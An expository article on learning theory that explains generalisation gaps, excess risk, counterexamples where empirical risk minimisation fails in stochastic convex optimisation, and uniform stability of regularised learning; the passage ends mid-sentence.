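# Uniform stability and learnability: bounding the generalisation gap and excess risk of regularised learning, with and without privacy noise

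## What is being bounded?

Statistical learning theory studies how well a model fitted to a finite sample will perform on cases outside that sample. Suppose a hospital fits a model to the records of ten thousand past patients and then applies it to new patients. The hospital can calculate the model's error on the past records, but it cares about the error on future patients, which it can't calculate because the distribution from which patients come is unknown. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far the error on future cases can exceed the error on past ones.

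One family of these bounds rests on stability. If replacing a single training example barely changes an algorithm's predictions, the fit cannot depend much on which examples happened to be sampled. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir, Nathan Srebro and Karthik Sridharan showed in *Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2009) and *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (2010) that an old technique, adding a small multiple of the squared length of the parameter vector to the training error, produces stability for a wide class of problems, including some where the usual method of proof fails. Differential privacy, a formal guarantee of confidentiality for the people in a dataset, also requires that no single record affect the output much, so the two subjects share a good deal of mathematics.

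### Risk, and the estimate of it

Let $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ be a sample of $n$ examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution $D$. A learner picks parameters $w$ from an allowed set $W$. The loss $f(w; z)$ measures how badly $w$ does on example $z$.

Logistic regression is a convenient running example. Each $z$ is a pair $(x, y)$: a vector $x$ of $d$ measurements on a patient, scaled so that its length $\|x\|$ is at most 1, and a label $y$ that is $+1$ if the patient returned to hospital within a month and $-1$ if not. The parameters are a vector $w$ with one weight per measurement and length at most $B$. The weighted sum $\langle w, x\rangle$ is a score whose sign is the prediction, and the loss is

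$$f(w; (x,y)) = \log\left(1 + e^{-y\langle w, x\rangle}\right).$$

The loss is almost zero when the score is large and has the right sign, but grows roughly in proportion to the size of the score when the sign is wrong. The vector $w = 0$ is a useful baseline because its loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ on every patient, whatever the label.

The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example, and the empirical risk is the average loss on the sample:

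$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\, f(w; z), \qquad F_S(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(w; z_i).$$

Practitioners usually call the empirical risk the training loss. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the $w$ in $W$ with the smallest $F_S(w)$. Regularised ERM adds a penalty on length and returns

$$\hat w_\lambda = \arg\min_{w \in W} \left( F_S(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 \right),$$

with $\lambda > 0$ setting the strength of the penalty. For the logistic loss this is norm-penalised logistic regression. Some teaching texts, among them the lecture notes in the University of Washington's *Convex Learning Problems*, write the penalty as $\lambda\|w\|^2$ without the half, so their constants differ from those of the research papers by factors of two.

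### The gap and the excess

The algorithm returns parameters $\hat w$. Their generalisation gap is $F(\hat w) - F_S(\hat w)$, the amount by which the training loss underestimates the population loss.

If someone fixes $w$ before seeing any data, the gap is easy to control. The losses $f(w; z_1), \dots, f(w; z_n)$ are independent random numbers with mean $F(w)$, and $F_S(w)$ is their average, so the gap has mean zero and shrinks as $n$ grows. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) shows that for a classifier whose loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the gap is at most $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. With ten thousand examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is about 1.2 percentage points.

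The argument fails when the data determine $w$. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, attribute this to using the same observations to select the model and to evaluate it, so that the losses are no longer independent of the model they measure. Suppose a thousand classifiers each label the same ten patients by tossing a coin. Each has a true error rate of one half, and its observed error rate is an unbiased estimate of that. Yet with probability about 62 per cent, at least one of the thousand labels all ten patients correctly. In that case ERM returns a classifier with zero empirical risk, even though its population risk is still one half.

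What a learner ultimately wants is a small excess risk, $F(\hat w) - F(w^\star)$, where $w^\star$ is the vector in $W$ with the smallest population risk. Usage varies here: Hardt and Recht warn that some authors say "excess risk" when they mean the gap. The two quantities are different, and adding and subtracting two empirical risks shows how they are related:

$$F(\hat w) - F(w^\star) = \underbrace{F(\hat w) - F_S(\hat w)}_{\text{generalisation gap}} + \underbrace{F_S(\hat w) - F_S(w^\star)}_{\text{optimisation error}} + \underbrace{F_S(w^\star) - F(w^\star)}_{\text{zero on average}}.$$

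Suppose the fitted model has empirical risk 0.30 and population risk 0.36, while $w^\star$ has empirical risk 0.34 and population risk 0.33. The generalisation gap is 0.06, the optimisation error is $-0.04$, and the sampling error at $w^\star$ is 0.01. They add up to an excess risk of 0.03.

The sampling error at $w^\star$ has expectation zero because $w^\star$ depends on the distribution and not on the sample, so the argument for a fixed $w$ applies. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, take expectations, which removes this term and leaves a two-part split. On any one sample the error fluctuates on a scale of $1/\sqrt n$, so a guarantee for that particular sample must account for it.

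The learner can control the optimisation error. For exact ERM it is never positive, since $\hat w$ minimises the empirical risk over $W$, which contains $w^\star$. (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen measure it from the smallest attainable empirical risk rather than from $F_S(w^\star)$, which makes it exactly zero for ERM.) For regularised ERM, the penalty can push the empirical risk of $\hat w_\lambda$ above that of $w^\star$, but by no more than $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w^\star\|^2$, because otherwise $w^\star$ would have a lower penalised empirical risk. For both methods, a bound on the expected excess risk therefore follows easily from a bound on the expected gap, which is why so much of the theory is about the gap.

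A small gap does not guarantee a small excess risk. In the logistic example, a rule that ignores its data and always returns $w = 0$ has a loss of 0.693 on every patient, so its empirical and population risks are equal and the gap is zero on every sample. The rule is also perfectly stable, since replacing a training example changes nothing. But if the best vector achieves a risk of 0.33, the rule's excess risk is 0.363, however many patients are in the sample. Apart from sampling noise, all of this excess is optimisation error in the decomposition. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* concludes that a good algorithm has to both fit its training set and be stable. The penalty weight $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between the two.

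### Steepness and curvature

The stability results require conditions on how steep the loss is as a function of $w$ and how much it bends.

A function $g$ is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. In symbols, for all $v$ and $w$ and every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$g(\alpha v + (1-\alpha) w) \le \alpha g(v) + (1-\alpha) g(w).$$

On the real line, $|w|$ and $w^2$ are convex, but $-w^2$ is not. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, which makes exact minimisation a realistic assumption.

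Steepness is the business of the Lipschitz constant. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance moved:

$$|g(v) - g(w)| \le L\,\|v - w\|.$$

The function $|w|$ is 1-Lipschitz. The square $w^2$ is not Lipschitz on the whole line, because its slope $2w$ grows without limit, but it is 2-Lipschitz on the interval from $-1$ to $1$.

Computing $L$ for the logistic loss takes one derivative. The gradient with respect to $w$ is

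$$\nabla_w f(w; (x,y)) = \frac{-y\,x}{1 + e^{\,y\langle w, x\rangle}}.$$

The denominator always exceeds 1 and $|y| = 1$, so the gradient is shorter than $x$, whose length is at most 1. The loss therefore changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, which gives $L = 1$, the value the University of Washington notes also use. Without the scaling, inputs of length up to $R$ would give $L = R$. If $w$ is confined to a ball of radius $B$, $L$ can be slightly smaller. The score is then at least $-B$, so the gradient has length at most $1/(1+e^{-B})$, or about 0.73 for $B = 1$. The same constraint bounds the loss by $M = \log(1 + e^B)$, or about 1.31 for $B = 1$.

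Strong convexity asks for a minimum amount of bend. A function is $\lambda$-strongly convex if the chord clears the graph by a margin that grows with the square of the distance between its ends:

$$g(\alpha v + (1-\alpha) w) \le \alpha g(v) + (1-\alpha) g(w) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\alpha(1-\alpha)\|v-w\|^2.$$

So at distance $r$ from the minimiser, the function is at least $\lambda r^2/2$ above its minimum. On the real line, the standard example is $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$. The function $|w|$ is convex but not strongly convex for any positive $\lambda$, because its graph between 1 and 2 is straight and coincides with its chord.

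Logistic loss is not strongly convex either, at least with more than one measurement per patient. Changing $w$ in a direction perpendicular to $x$ leaves the score $\langle w, x\rangle$ unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction. Averaging over patients does not always remove the flatness. With more measurements than patients, some direction is perpendicular to every $x$ in the sample, so the empirical risk is flat along it. Adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ makes both the loss and the empirical risk $\lambda$-strongly convex, because the sum of a convex function and a $\lambda$-strongly convex function is $\lambda$-strongly convex. It can also make the loss slightly steeper. On a ball of radius $B$ the penalty has slope up to $\lambda B$, so the penalised logistic loss is $(1 + \lambda B)$-Lipschitz, but on an unbounded set it would not be Lipschitz.

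### The classical route: uniform convergence

Long before anyone used stability in this way, learning theorists had a different method for dealing with a data-dependent $\hat w$. If the empirical risk is close to the population risk for every $w$ in the set simultaneously, then it is close for $\hat w$, however the data led to that choice. Uniform convergence is the requirement that

$$\sup_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_S \left[\, \sup_{w \in W} |F(w) - F_S(w)| \,\right] \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

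The inner supremum covers all parameters, and the outer one demands a single rate for all distributions.

Learnability also requires a single rate. A problem is learnable if there are a rule $A$ and a sequence $\varepsilon(n)$ going to zero such that $A$ has expected excess risk at most $\varepsilon(n)$ under every distribution $D$. The rate cannot depend on $D$ because nobody knows $D$ in practice, so we couldn't use a distribution-specific rate to decide how much data to collect.

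In supervised classification and regression, where the task is to predict a label, a problem is learnable if and only if uniform convergence holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trace the result for binary classification to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who showed in 1971 that uniform convergence follows when the class of classifiers has finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many points the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is infinite, distribution-independent learning is impossible. Noga Alon and colleagues proved the counterpart for regression in 1997, using a similar measure of richness for real-valued functions. The equivalence also settles how to learn these problems, since ERM always works under uniform convergence.

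This theory covers the logistic example. *Stochastic Convex Optimization* proves a bound for losses that depend on $w$ through a linear score. For inputs of length at most 1, the largest gap over the whole ball is at most a constant times $B\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$, whatever the dimension $d$. So logistic regression is learnable without any appeal to stability, unlike the problems that made stability indispensable. It is still a useful example because every constant is easy to compute.

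### Vapnik's General Learning Setting

Vapnik also proposed the General Learning Setting, which covers much more than predicting labels. A problem in this setting consists of a set of hypotheses, a set of possible examples, and a loss $f(h; z)$ for each hypothesis $h$ and example $z$. The learner knows everything except the distribution of $z$. (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also assume that the loss is bounded.) An example need not contain a label. In $k$-means clustering, $h$ is a set of $k$ centres and the loss is the squared distance from $z$ to the nearest one. In density estimation, $h$ is a probability density and the loss is $-\log h(z)$.

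Stochastic convex optimisation is the special case in which the hypotheses are vectors $w$ in a closed, bounded, convex set and the loss is convex and Lipschitz in $w$ for every $z$. The vectors may lie in a Hilbert space, which is Euclidean space with infinitely many coordinates allowed. For example, when choosing a site $w$ for a depot, $z$ could be the address of a random customer and the loss could be the distance $\|w - z\|$. This loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz in $w$, but the theorem for linear scores does not apply because the loss depends on the whole position of $w$, not just on a single weighted sum of its coordinates.

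Beyond convexity and the Lipschitz condition, nothing restricts how the loss varies with $z$, so each example can be treated as an arbitrary convex function of limited steepness. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that supervised problems rarely have this freedom. For a reasonable loss to be convex in $w$ under both a positive and a negative label, the prediction must be both convex and concave in $w$, and therefore linear. This partly explains why the classical equivalence could seem to hold for learning in general.

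The four researchers, then at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, came to the problem from online learning. In that setting, the learner chooses a vector $w_i$ before seeing the $i$-th loss function, which an adversary may pick. The learner's regret is its average loss minus that of the best fixed vector in hindsight. Martin Zinkevich had proved in 2003 that a simple gradient method has regret shrinking like $1/\sqrt n$, assuming only convexity, the Lipschitz condition and a bounded set. *Stochastic Convex Optimization* asks whether those assumptions are also enough when the examples form a random sample and the learner minimises the empirical risk. Stability was already known to be sufficient for learning by ERM. A companion paper from the same 2009 conference, *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, asks whether it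 is also necessary outside supervised prediction, where uniform convergence can no longer be relied on. The 2010 article joins the two lines of work and asks what characterises the learnable problems in Vapnik's setting. It ignores computing time, so the question is only whether a finite sample contains enough information for some rule, however slow, to get close to $F(w^\star)$.

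## When does minimising training error fail?

Zinkevich's regret bound implies that every bounded, convex, Lipschitz problem is learnable. A learner can run the online gradient method once through a random sample and average the vectors it chose along the way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recall that this average has excess risk of order $BL\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This bound does not depend on the dimension, so the result holds even in a Hilbert space. ERM can fail completely on such problems, even though it makes fuller use of the sample.

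### The unrecorded coordinate

The task is to find the centre of an unknown distribution of points, as in the depot problem, but with some data missing. Each example is a pair $(x, a)$, where $x$ is a point in the unit ball and $a$ is a list of zeros and ones. The entry $a_i$ is 1 if the record includes the $i$-th coordinate of $x$ and 0 if that coordinate is missing. The loss is the distance from $w$ to $x$ over the recorded coordinates only:

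$$f(w; (x,a)) = \sqrt{\sum_i a_i\,(w_i - x_i)^2}, \qquad \|w\| \le 1.$$

This loss is convex in $w$. It is also 1-Lipschitz, because leaving out coordinates never increases a distance. Suppose that $x$ is always the origin and that a fair coin decides each $a_i$ independently. Then $w = 0$ is optimal, with population risk 0.

Take $n = 10$ examples in $d = 1024$ dimensions. A particular coordinate is missing from all ten records with probability $2^{-10} = 1/1024$, so on average one coordinate is never recorded. The probability that there is at least one is

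$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{1024} \approx 0.632.$$

Suppose it is coordinate 700, and let $e_{700}$ be the vector with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere. The loss of $e_{700}$ on an example is $a_{700}$, which is 0 in all ten records, so its empirical risk is 0, the smallest possible, and ERM may return it. On a fresh example $a_{700}$ equals 1 half the time, so the population risk of $e_{700}$ is 1/2. The same calculation works for any $n$ with $d = 2^n$, and the probability that some coordinate is 0 in all $n$ records is always above $1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63.

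With ten more examples the learner would succeed here, since the expected number of unrecorded coordinates falls to about 0.001. In infinitely many dimensions, more data doesn't help. If $a$ is an infinite sequence of coin tosses, then for every $n$ some coordinate is missing from all $n$ records with probability 1. ERM can then have excess risk 1/2 at every sample size, on a single problem with a single distribution. Uniform convergence also fails, because the gap at the bad vector is also 1/2.

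### Making the bad minimiser unique

The origin also has zero empirical risk in this example, so a sensible rule for breaking ties would avoid the trouble. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remove that way out by adding a small term to every loss:

$$0.01 \sum_i 2^{-i}(w_i - 1)^2.$$

The new loss is strictly convex, so the empirical risk has only one minimiser $\hat w$. If coordinate $j$ is unrecorded, the added term is the only part of the empirical risk that depends on $w_j$, and it is smallest at $w_j = 1$. Without the constraint $\|w\| \le 1$, any minimiser would therefore have length at least 1. It follows that the constrained minimiser sits on the boundary of the ball, with length exactly 1, and

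$$F(\hat w) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i a_i \hat w_i^2} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\textstyle\sum_i a_i \hat w_i^2 \;=\; \tfrac12\|\hat w\|^2 \;=\; \tfrac12.$$

(The second step uses $\sqrt t \ge t$ for $t$ between 0 and 1.) The origin has population risk 0.01, so the excess risk of the only empirical minimiser is at least 0.49, however large the sample.

However, the bad vector's advantage in empirical risk is tiny. In the ten-example case, if coordinate 700 is the only unrecorded one, the minimiser is exactly $e_{700}$. Its empirical risk is lower than the origin's by $0.01 \times 2^{-700}$, or about $10^{-213}$, which is too small a difference for ordinary floating-point arithmetic to resolve. Burla and Livni (2026) point out in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that the construction needs a dimension exponential in the sample size, and that even then some vectors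 with empirical risk exponentially close to the minimum have low population risk. The 2010 example therefore rules out a general guarantee for exact minimisers, but leaves open whether approximate ones, which are all that anyone computes, must fail too.

### Why a norm constraint does not repair it

In the missing-data problem (without the 0.01 term), penalising the length of $w$ behaves quite differently from limiting it. People often treat the penalty as a stand-in for the limit, which is reasonable for linear predictors because their guarantees come from uniform convergence over a ball.

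Suppose the learner fixes a radius $r$ before seeing any data and minimises empirical risk over $\|w\| \le r$. If $x$ is always the origin, ERM may return $r e_j$ for an unrecorded $j$, with population risk $r/2$, so $r$ must be near 0 to keep the excess risk small. If $x$ is always $e_1$, the best vector in the ball is $r e_1$, with risk $(1-r)/2$, while $e_1$ has risk 0, so $r$ must be near 1. For any $r$, the excess risk can therefore be at least 1/4 under one of these two distributions. Shrinking the ball also does not restore uniform convergence, because the generalisation gap at $r e_j$ is $r/2$ for every sample size.

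A penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ with $\lambda = 0.1$ works for both distributions. Under the first, the penalised empirical risk is smallest at the origin. Under the second, it is smallest at $e_1$ if at least a tenth of the records include the first coordinate. The length of the solution depends on the data, unlike a radius chosen in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that regularised ERM, with $\lambda$ shrinking at a suitable rate, succeeds on every bounded, convex, Lipschitz problem.

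### ERM without uniform convergence

If the penalty becomes part of the loss itself, the result is a new learning problem,

$$f_\lambda(w;(x,a)) = f(w;(x,a)) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

which is $\lambda$-strongly convex. Plain ERM works for any problem of this kind when $\lambda$ is fixed. With $x$ at the origin it is easy to see why, since $w = 0$ minimises both the empirical and the population risk. But consider the vector $t e_j$, of length $t$ along an unrecorded coordinate:

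$$F_S(t e_j) = \frac{\lambda}{2}t^2, \qquad F(t e_j) = \frac{t}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}t^2.$$

The gap is $t/2$, and at $t = 1$ it is 1/2 for every $n$. So ERM succeeds while uniform convergence fails. Many proofs need the two risks to agree only near the optimum, but they differ there too. For $\lambda < 1$, the vectors with excess risk at most $\tau$ include $\tau e_j$, where the gap is $\tau/2$ for every $n$.

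The missing uniformity matters in practice because ERM's guarantee does not easily extend to approximate minimisers. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $t = 0.141$, the empirical risk of $t e_j$ is only 0.001 above the minimum, but its population risk is about 0.072 above. An optimiser that stops within 0.001 of the best training error may therefore have an excess risk seventy times as large. In general, the excess empirical risk has to be of the order of the square of the target excess population risk. For losses that depend on $w$ through a linear score, plus the same penalty, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a much better bound, in which the excess population risk is at most twice the excess empirical risk, plus a term of order $1/(\lambda n)$.

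### Vapnik's theorem on strict consistency

A theorem by Vapnik and Chervonenkis seems to rule all this out. The theorem, which Vapnik dates to 1989 in *Crucial questions of theory*, is that ERM is consistent if and only if uniform convergence holds. But "consistent" here is a stronger condition than the excess risk of ERM going to zero.

Vapnik had a reason for the stronger version. Take any hopeless learning problem and add one hypothesis whose loss is lower than that of every other hypothesis on every example. ERM now always returns the new hypothesis and is always right, however wildly the other empirical risks behave. To exclude such trivial successes, Vapnik required strict consistency, meaning that for every threshold $c$,

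$$\inf_{w:\,F(w) \ge c} F_S(w) \;\to\; \inf_{w:\,F(w)\ge c} F(w) \quad \text{in probability}.$$

In other words, among all $w$ with population risk at least $c$, the smallest empirical risk must still approach the smallest population risk. This is equivalent to one-sided uniform convergence, in which the largest value of $F(w) - F_S(w)$ goes to zero.

The strongly convex example fails this test. Let $\lambda = 1/2$ and $c = 0.1$. The vector $0.2 e_j$ has population risk 0.11, which is above $c$, so it is kept, but its empirical risk is 0.01. The smallest empirical risk among the vectors kept is therefore at most 0.01 at every sample size, when it should approach at least 0.1. Although a bad vector's empirical risk can be far below its population risk, it is never below the origin's, which is 0, so ERM still gets the right answer.

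So the theorem stands, and the example simply falls outside its definition. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that strict consistency is too strict. It was meant to exclude only trivial problems, yet it also excludes stochastic convex problems in which no single hypothesis dominates. (They put $x$ at the origin only to keep the algebra short.)

### How many examples ERM needs in dimension $d$

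In finitely many dimensions, ERM succeeds given enough data. The standard proof covers the ball with a fine grid of points and shows that empirical and population risk are close at each of them. The Lipschitz condition then extends this to the vectors in between. The number of grid points grows exponentially with $d$, but the bound depends only on its logarithm. With $B = L = 1$, about $d/\tau^2$ examples therefore suffice, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the two risks within $\tau$ of each other throughout the ball. The 2010 counterexample shows only that ERM needs about $\log d$ examples, which is far below this upper bound.

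Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, closed most of it. The traps in the 2010 example are the coordinate axes, and $d$ dimensions have only $d$ of those. Feldman's traps are not perpendicular, merely well separated. There is room in $d$ dimensions for at least $2^{d/6}$ unit vectors such that any two have inner product at most 1/2. An example is a random subset $V$ of these vectors that includes each with probability 1/2, and the loss is

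$$g_V(w) = \max\left\{\tfrac12,\; \max_{v \in V}\,\langle v, w\rangle\right\}.$$

At one of the special vectors $v$, this loss is 1 if $v$ belongs to $V$ and 1/2 if it does not. A vector missing from all $n$ subsets therefore has empirical risk 1/2, the minimum, but population risk 3/4. The origin has population risk 1/2, so the excess is 1/4. Each vector is missing from all $n$ subsets with probability $2^{-n}$, and there are $2^{d/6}$ vectors, so whenever $n \le d/6$ at least one is missing with probability above 1/2. The calculation is the same as before, but for ten examples the 1,024 special vectors fit into 60 dimensions instead of 1,024.

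Feldman shows that several natural restrictions do not help. Smooth losses still allow a constant excess risk (1/128) when $n \le d/6$. So does adding a small multiple of the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, the penalty that statisticians use to encourage sparse solutions. A version based on error-correcting codes needs at most $d/2$ different loss functions, each computable in time proportional to $d$, so ERM can fail even when the losses are few and easy to compute. The Lipschitz condition, however, is essential. If the losses are convex with values between 0 and 1 but may be arbitrarily steep, ERM can fail in the plane for every sample size. The counterexample uses evenly spaced directions around a circle, with a loss that climbs from 0 to 1 very close to each direction in a random subset. Any number of directions fit because the losses can be arbitrarily steep. Other algorithms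 still solve such problems in a disc with about $1/\tau^2$ examples.

To see how the number of examples needed depends on accuracy, Feldman lowered the probability that a subset includes a given vector from 1/2 to $2\tau$. A missing vector then has excess risk $\tau$, and ruling out all such vectors takes on the order of $d/\tau$ examples. The lower bound for uniform convergence is of order $d/\tau^2$, which matches the grid argument. Whether ERM itself needed $d/\tau$ or $d/\tau^2$ remained open for seven years.

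Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that about $d/\tau + 1/\tau^2$ examples are enough for every empirical minimiser, which agrees with Feldman's lower bound up to logarithms. They explain the saving with coins. Telling a coin of bias $\frac12 + \tau$ from one of bias $\frac12 - \tau$ takes about $1/\tau^2$ tosses, but telling bias $\tau$ from bias $2\tau$ takes only about $1/\tau$. The relevant coin here is the amount by which a loss exceeds its tangent at the population minimiser $w^\star$:

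$$D_z(w) = f(w;z) - f(w^\star;z) - \langle \nabla f(w^\star;z),\, w - w^\star\rangle.$$

Convexity makes this non-negative. When $w^\star$ lies inside the ball, the population gradient there is zero, so the mean of $D_z(w)$ is exactly the excess risk of $w$. A bounded, non-negative quantity with a small mean also has a small variance. If $w$ has excess risk at least $2\tau$, the chance that the sample average of $D_z(w)$ is below $\tau$ is therefore exponentially small in $\tau n$, and checking this over a grid takes about $d/\tau$ examples. The tangent terms remain. They depend only on the average gradient at the single point $w^\star$, whose length is about $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension, and controlling it takes the other $1/\tau^2$. (When $w^\star$ lies on the boundary the proof needs an extra step.)

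The next table leaves out constants and logarithms, which are not small. The theorem of Carmon and colleagues, for instance, uses $3d\ln(40/\tau)/\tau + 40/\tau^2$ examples to guarantee an excess risk of $40\tau$ with probability 3/4.

| Guarantee | Examples needed | With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\tau = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical and population risk agree for every $w$ | $d/\tau^2$ | 100,000,000 |
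| Every empirical minimiser has small excess risk | $d/\tau + 1/\tau^2$ | 1,010,000 |
| A well-chosen algorithm has small excess risk | $1/\tau^2$ | 10,000 |

ERM therefore does much better than uniform convergence would suggest, but in this case it is still a hundred times worse than what a learner can achieve.

Feldman's example has the same weakness as the first version of the 2010 one, because the origin is also an empirical minimiser and a good one. Feldman asked whether a unique bad minimiser was possible with dimension proportional to the sample size, and suspected that it would be hard to arrange. In February 2026, Burla and Livni showed that it is possible. In their problem $d = 6n$, and with probability at least 1/2 the empirical minimiser is unique and has an excess risk that does not shrink as $n$ grows. The excess risk also does not shrink for any vector whose empirical risk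 is within order $n^{-3/2}$ of the minimum.

Adding a random linear term to Feldman's loss would move the minimiser away from the origin but could not direct it towards the bad vector, because that vector depends on the sample and linear losses converge uniformly. Burla and Livni instead split $w$ into two blocks. A linear term makes the first block encode which examples are in the sample. A convex term linking the blocks then lowers the loss when the second block points towards the Feldman vector that is bad for that sample, so the minimiser overfits.

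Their loss is strongly convex, but ERM can still fail because $\lambda$ is only $n^{-3/2}$. The guarantee for strongly convex ERM is of order $1/(\lambda n)$, which is useful only when $\lambda$ is much larger than $1/n$. Here it equals $\sqrt n$.

This failure is much more serious than one that depends on a margin of $10^{-213}$, because an optimiser can reach the precision involved. With $n = 10{,}000$, the theorem covers every vector whose empirical risk is within about a millionth of the minimum, up to a constant. Gradient descent also overfits on this problem if it runs long enough. However, every problem has a good vector whose empirical risk is within order $n^{-1/2}$ of the minimum, about 0.01 here, because regularised ERM finds one. Nobody knows whether all approximate minimisers can fail at precisions between $n^{-3/2}$ and $n^{-1/2}$.

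### Are the examples artificial?

These are all worst cases, and data such as randomly erased coordinates of the origin do not arise in practice. In much of everyday statistics, uniform convergence holds, so minimising training error does not fail in this way. The main case is a linear predictor with bounded norm, such as the logistic regression in the hospital example.

The usual proof for linear predictors measures how well the class can fit pure noise. Let $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$ be random signs and let every input have length at most $X$. The average correlation of the best predictor with these signs, known as the Rademacher complexity, is

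$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_{\|w\| \le B} \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\langle w, x_i\rangle \;=\; B\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i x_i\right\| \;\le\; \frac{BX}{\sqrt n}.$$

The last step holds because the cross terms between different examples average to zero. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) contains a machine-checked proof of this inequality.

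The unrecorded coordinate does no harm here because each input has length 1. Such an input can have at most four coordinates of size 1/2 or more, so it cannot put large weight on each of hundreds of directions that the sample missed. In the counterexample, by contrast, each record gives full weight to about half of all the coordinates, however many there are.

However, linear prediction is not always safe when the predictor computes many scores instead of one. A classifier with many categories uses a matrix $W$ to compute a vector of scores $Wx$, and a convex loss is applied to the whole vector. In *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, Magen and Shamir (2023) studied matrices within a fixed distance of a reference matrix, such as the initialisation used in training. They show that uniform convergence fails for this class when there are enough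 outputs, even though stochastic gradient descent can learn it from a number of examples that does not depend on the size of the matrix. They describe the class as arguably more natural than earlier synthetic constructions, although their proof still uses a specially built loss function.

*Complexity of Vector-valued Prediction* (Schliserman and Koren, 2024) shows that, up to logarithms, ERM with $k$ outputs needs $k/\tau^2$ examples in the worst case, which for $k = 1$ is the familiar rate for linear predictors. The paper also shows how to rewrite any stochastic convex problem in $d$ dimensions as a linear prediction problem with about $d$ outputs. A solution to the prediction problem then gives a solution to the original with at most order $1/\sqrt n$ of additional excess risk. The missing-data problem can therefore be rewritten as a prediction problem. This weakens the objection that it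 is artificial but doesn't fully answer it, since the resulting losses need not resemble any that a practitioner would choose.

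## Why does insensitivity to one example limit overfitting?

Regularised ERM solves the missing-data problem even though uniform convergence fails there, so its guarantee must rest on how the rule uses its data and not on the size of the set $W$. The relevant property is stability. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced the version that most later work uses, in terms of removing one example from the sample. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, replace the example instead, which keeps the sample size fixed. In their form, a learning rule $A$ has uniform stability $\gamma$ if

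$$|f(A(S); z) - f(A(S'); z)| \le \gamma$$

for every two samples $S$ and $S'$ of size $n$ that differ in a single example, and for every test example $z$.

This definition does not involve the distribution $D$, so the inequality must hold for every sample, however unlikely, and for every test patient, even one unlike anyone in the data. Normally $\gamma$ depends on $n$, and it can shrink no faster than $1/n$ unless the rule ignores its data. Replacing examples one at a time turns any sample into any other in $n$ steps, so if two samples lead to losses that differ by $c$ at some test point, at least one step changes the loss there by $c/n$ or more.

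### Swapping a training example for a fresh one

The expected generalisation gap of a uniformly stable rule is at most $\gamma$. The proof uses a sample $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ and $n$ further examples $z_1', \dots, z_n'$, all drawn independently from the same distribution. Let $S^{(i)}$ be the sample $S$ with $z_i$ replaced by $z_i'$.

The example $z_i'$ played no part in choosing $A(S)$, so it serves as a fresh test case:

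$$\mathbb{E}\,F(A(S)) = \mathbb{E}\,f(A(S); z_i').$$

The empirical risk is an average of terms $f(A(S); z_i)$, where the rule has already seen the example on which we measure the loss. Now exchange $z_i$ and $z_i'$. They are independent draws from $D$, so the exchange leaves the joint distribution of all the examples unchanged, and with it every expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}\,f(A(S); z_i) = \mathbb{E}\,f(A(S^{(i)}); z_i').$$

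Suppose the $i$-th patient in the hospital's sample is Ann and the fresh patient is Ben. The reverse was just as likely. So a model trained with Ann has the same expected loss on Ann as a model trained with Ben in her place has on Ben.

Averaging both equations over $i$ and subtracting gives the replace-one identity:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[F(A(S)) - F_S(A(S))] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\,[f(A(S); z_i') - f(A(S^{(i)}); z_i')].$$

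Each term on the right compares two models on the same test example, one trained without it and one trained with it. Their training samples differ in only one example, so under uniform stability each term is at most $\gamma$ in absolute value, and so is the expected gap.

Only that last step uses stability. The identity holds for every rule, with no assumption about convexity or dimension, provided that the examples are independent and the expectations exist. So, on average, the amount of overfitting equals the rule's sensitivity to the example on which we measure the loss.

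We can check the identity using ERM on the infinite-dimensional missing-data problem. Suppose $x$ is always the origin and ERM returns $e_j$ for the first coordinate $j$ that is missing from every training record. Its loss on a new record is 1/2 on average. If ERM had also trained on that record, it would have picked a coordinate missing from that record too, and its loss there would have been 0. The right-hand side of the identity is therefore 1/2, which matches the gap found earlier.

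### From the gap to the excess risk

In expectation, the excess risk is the generalisation gap plus the optimisation error. Since the expected gap is at most $\gamma$,

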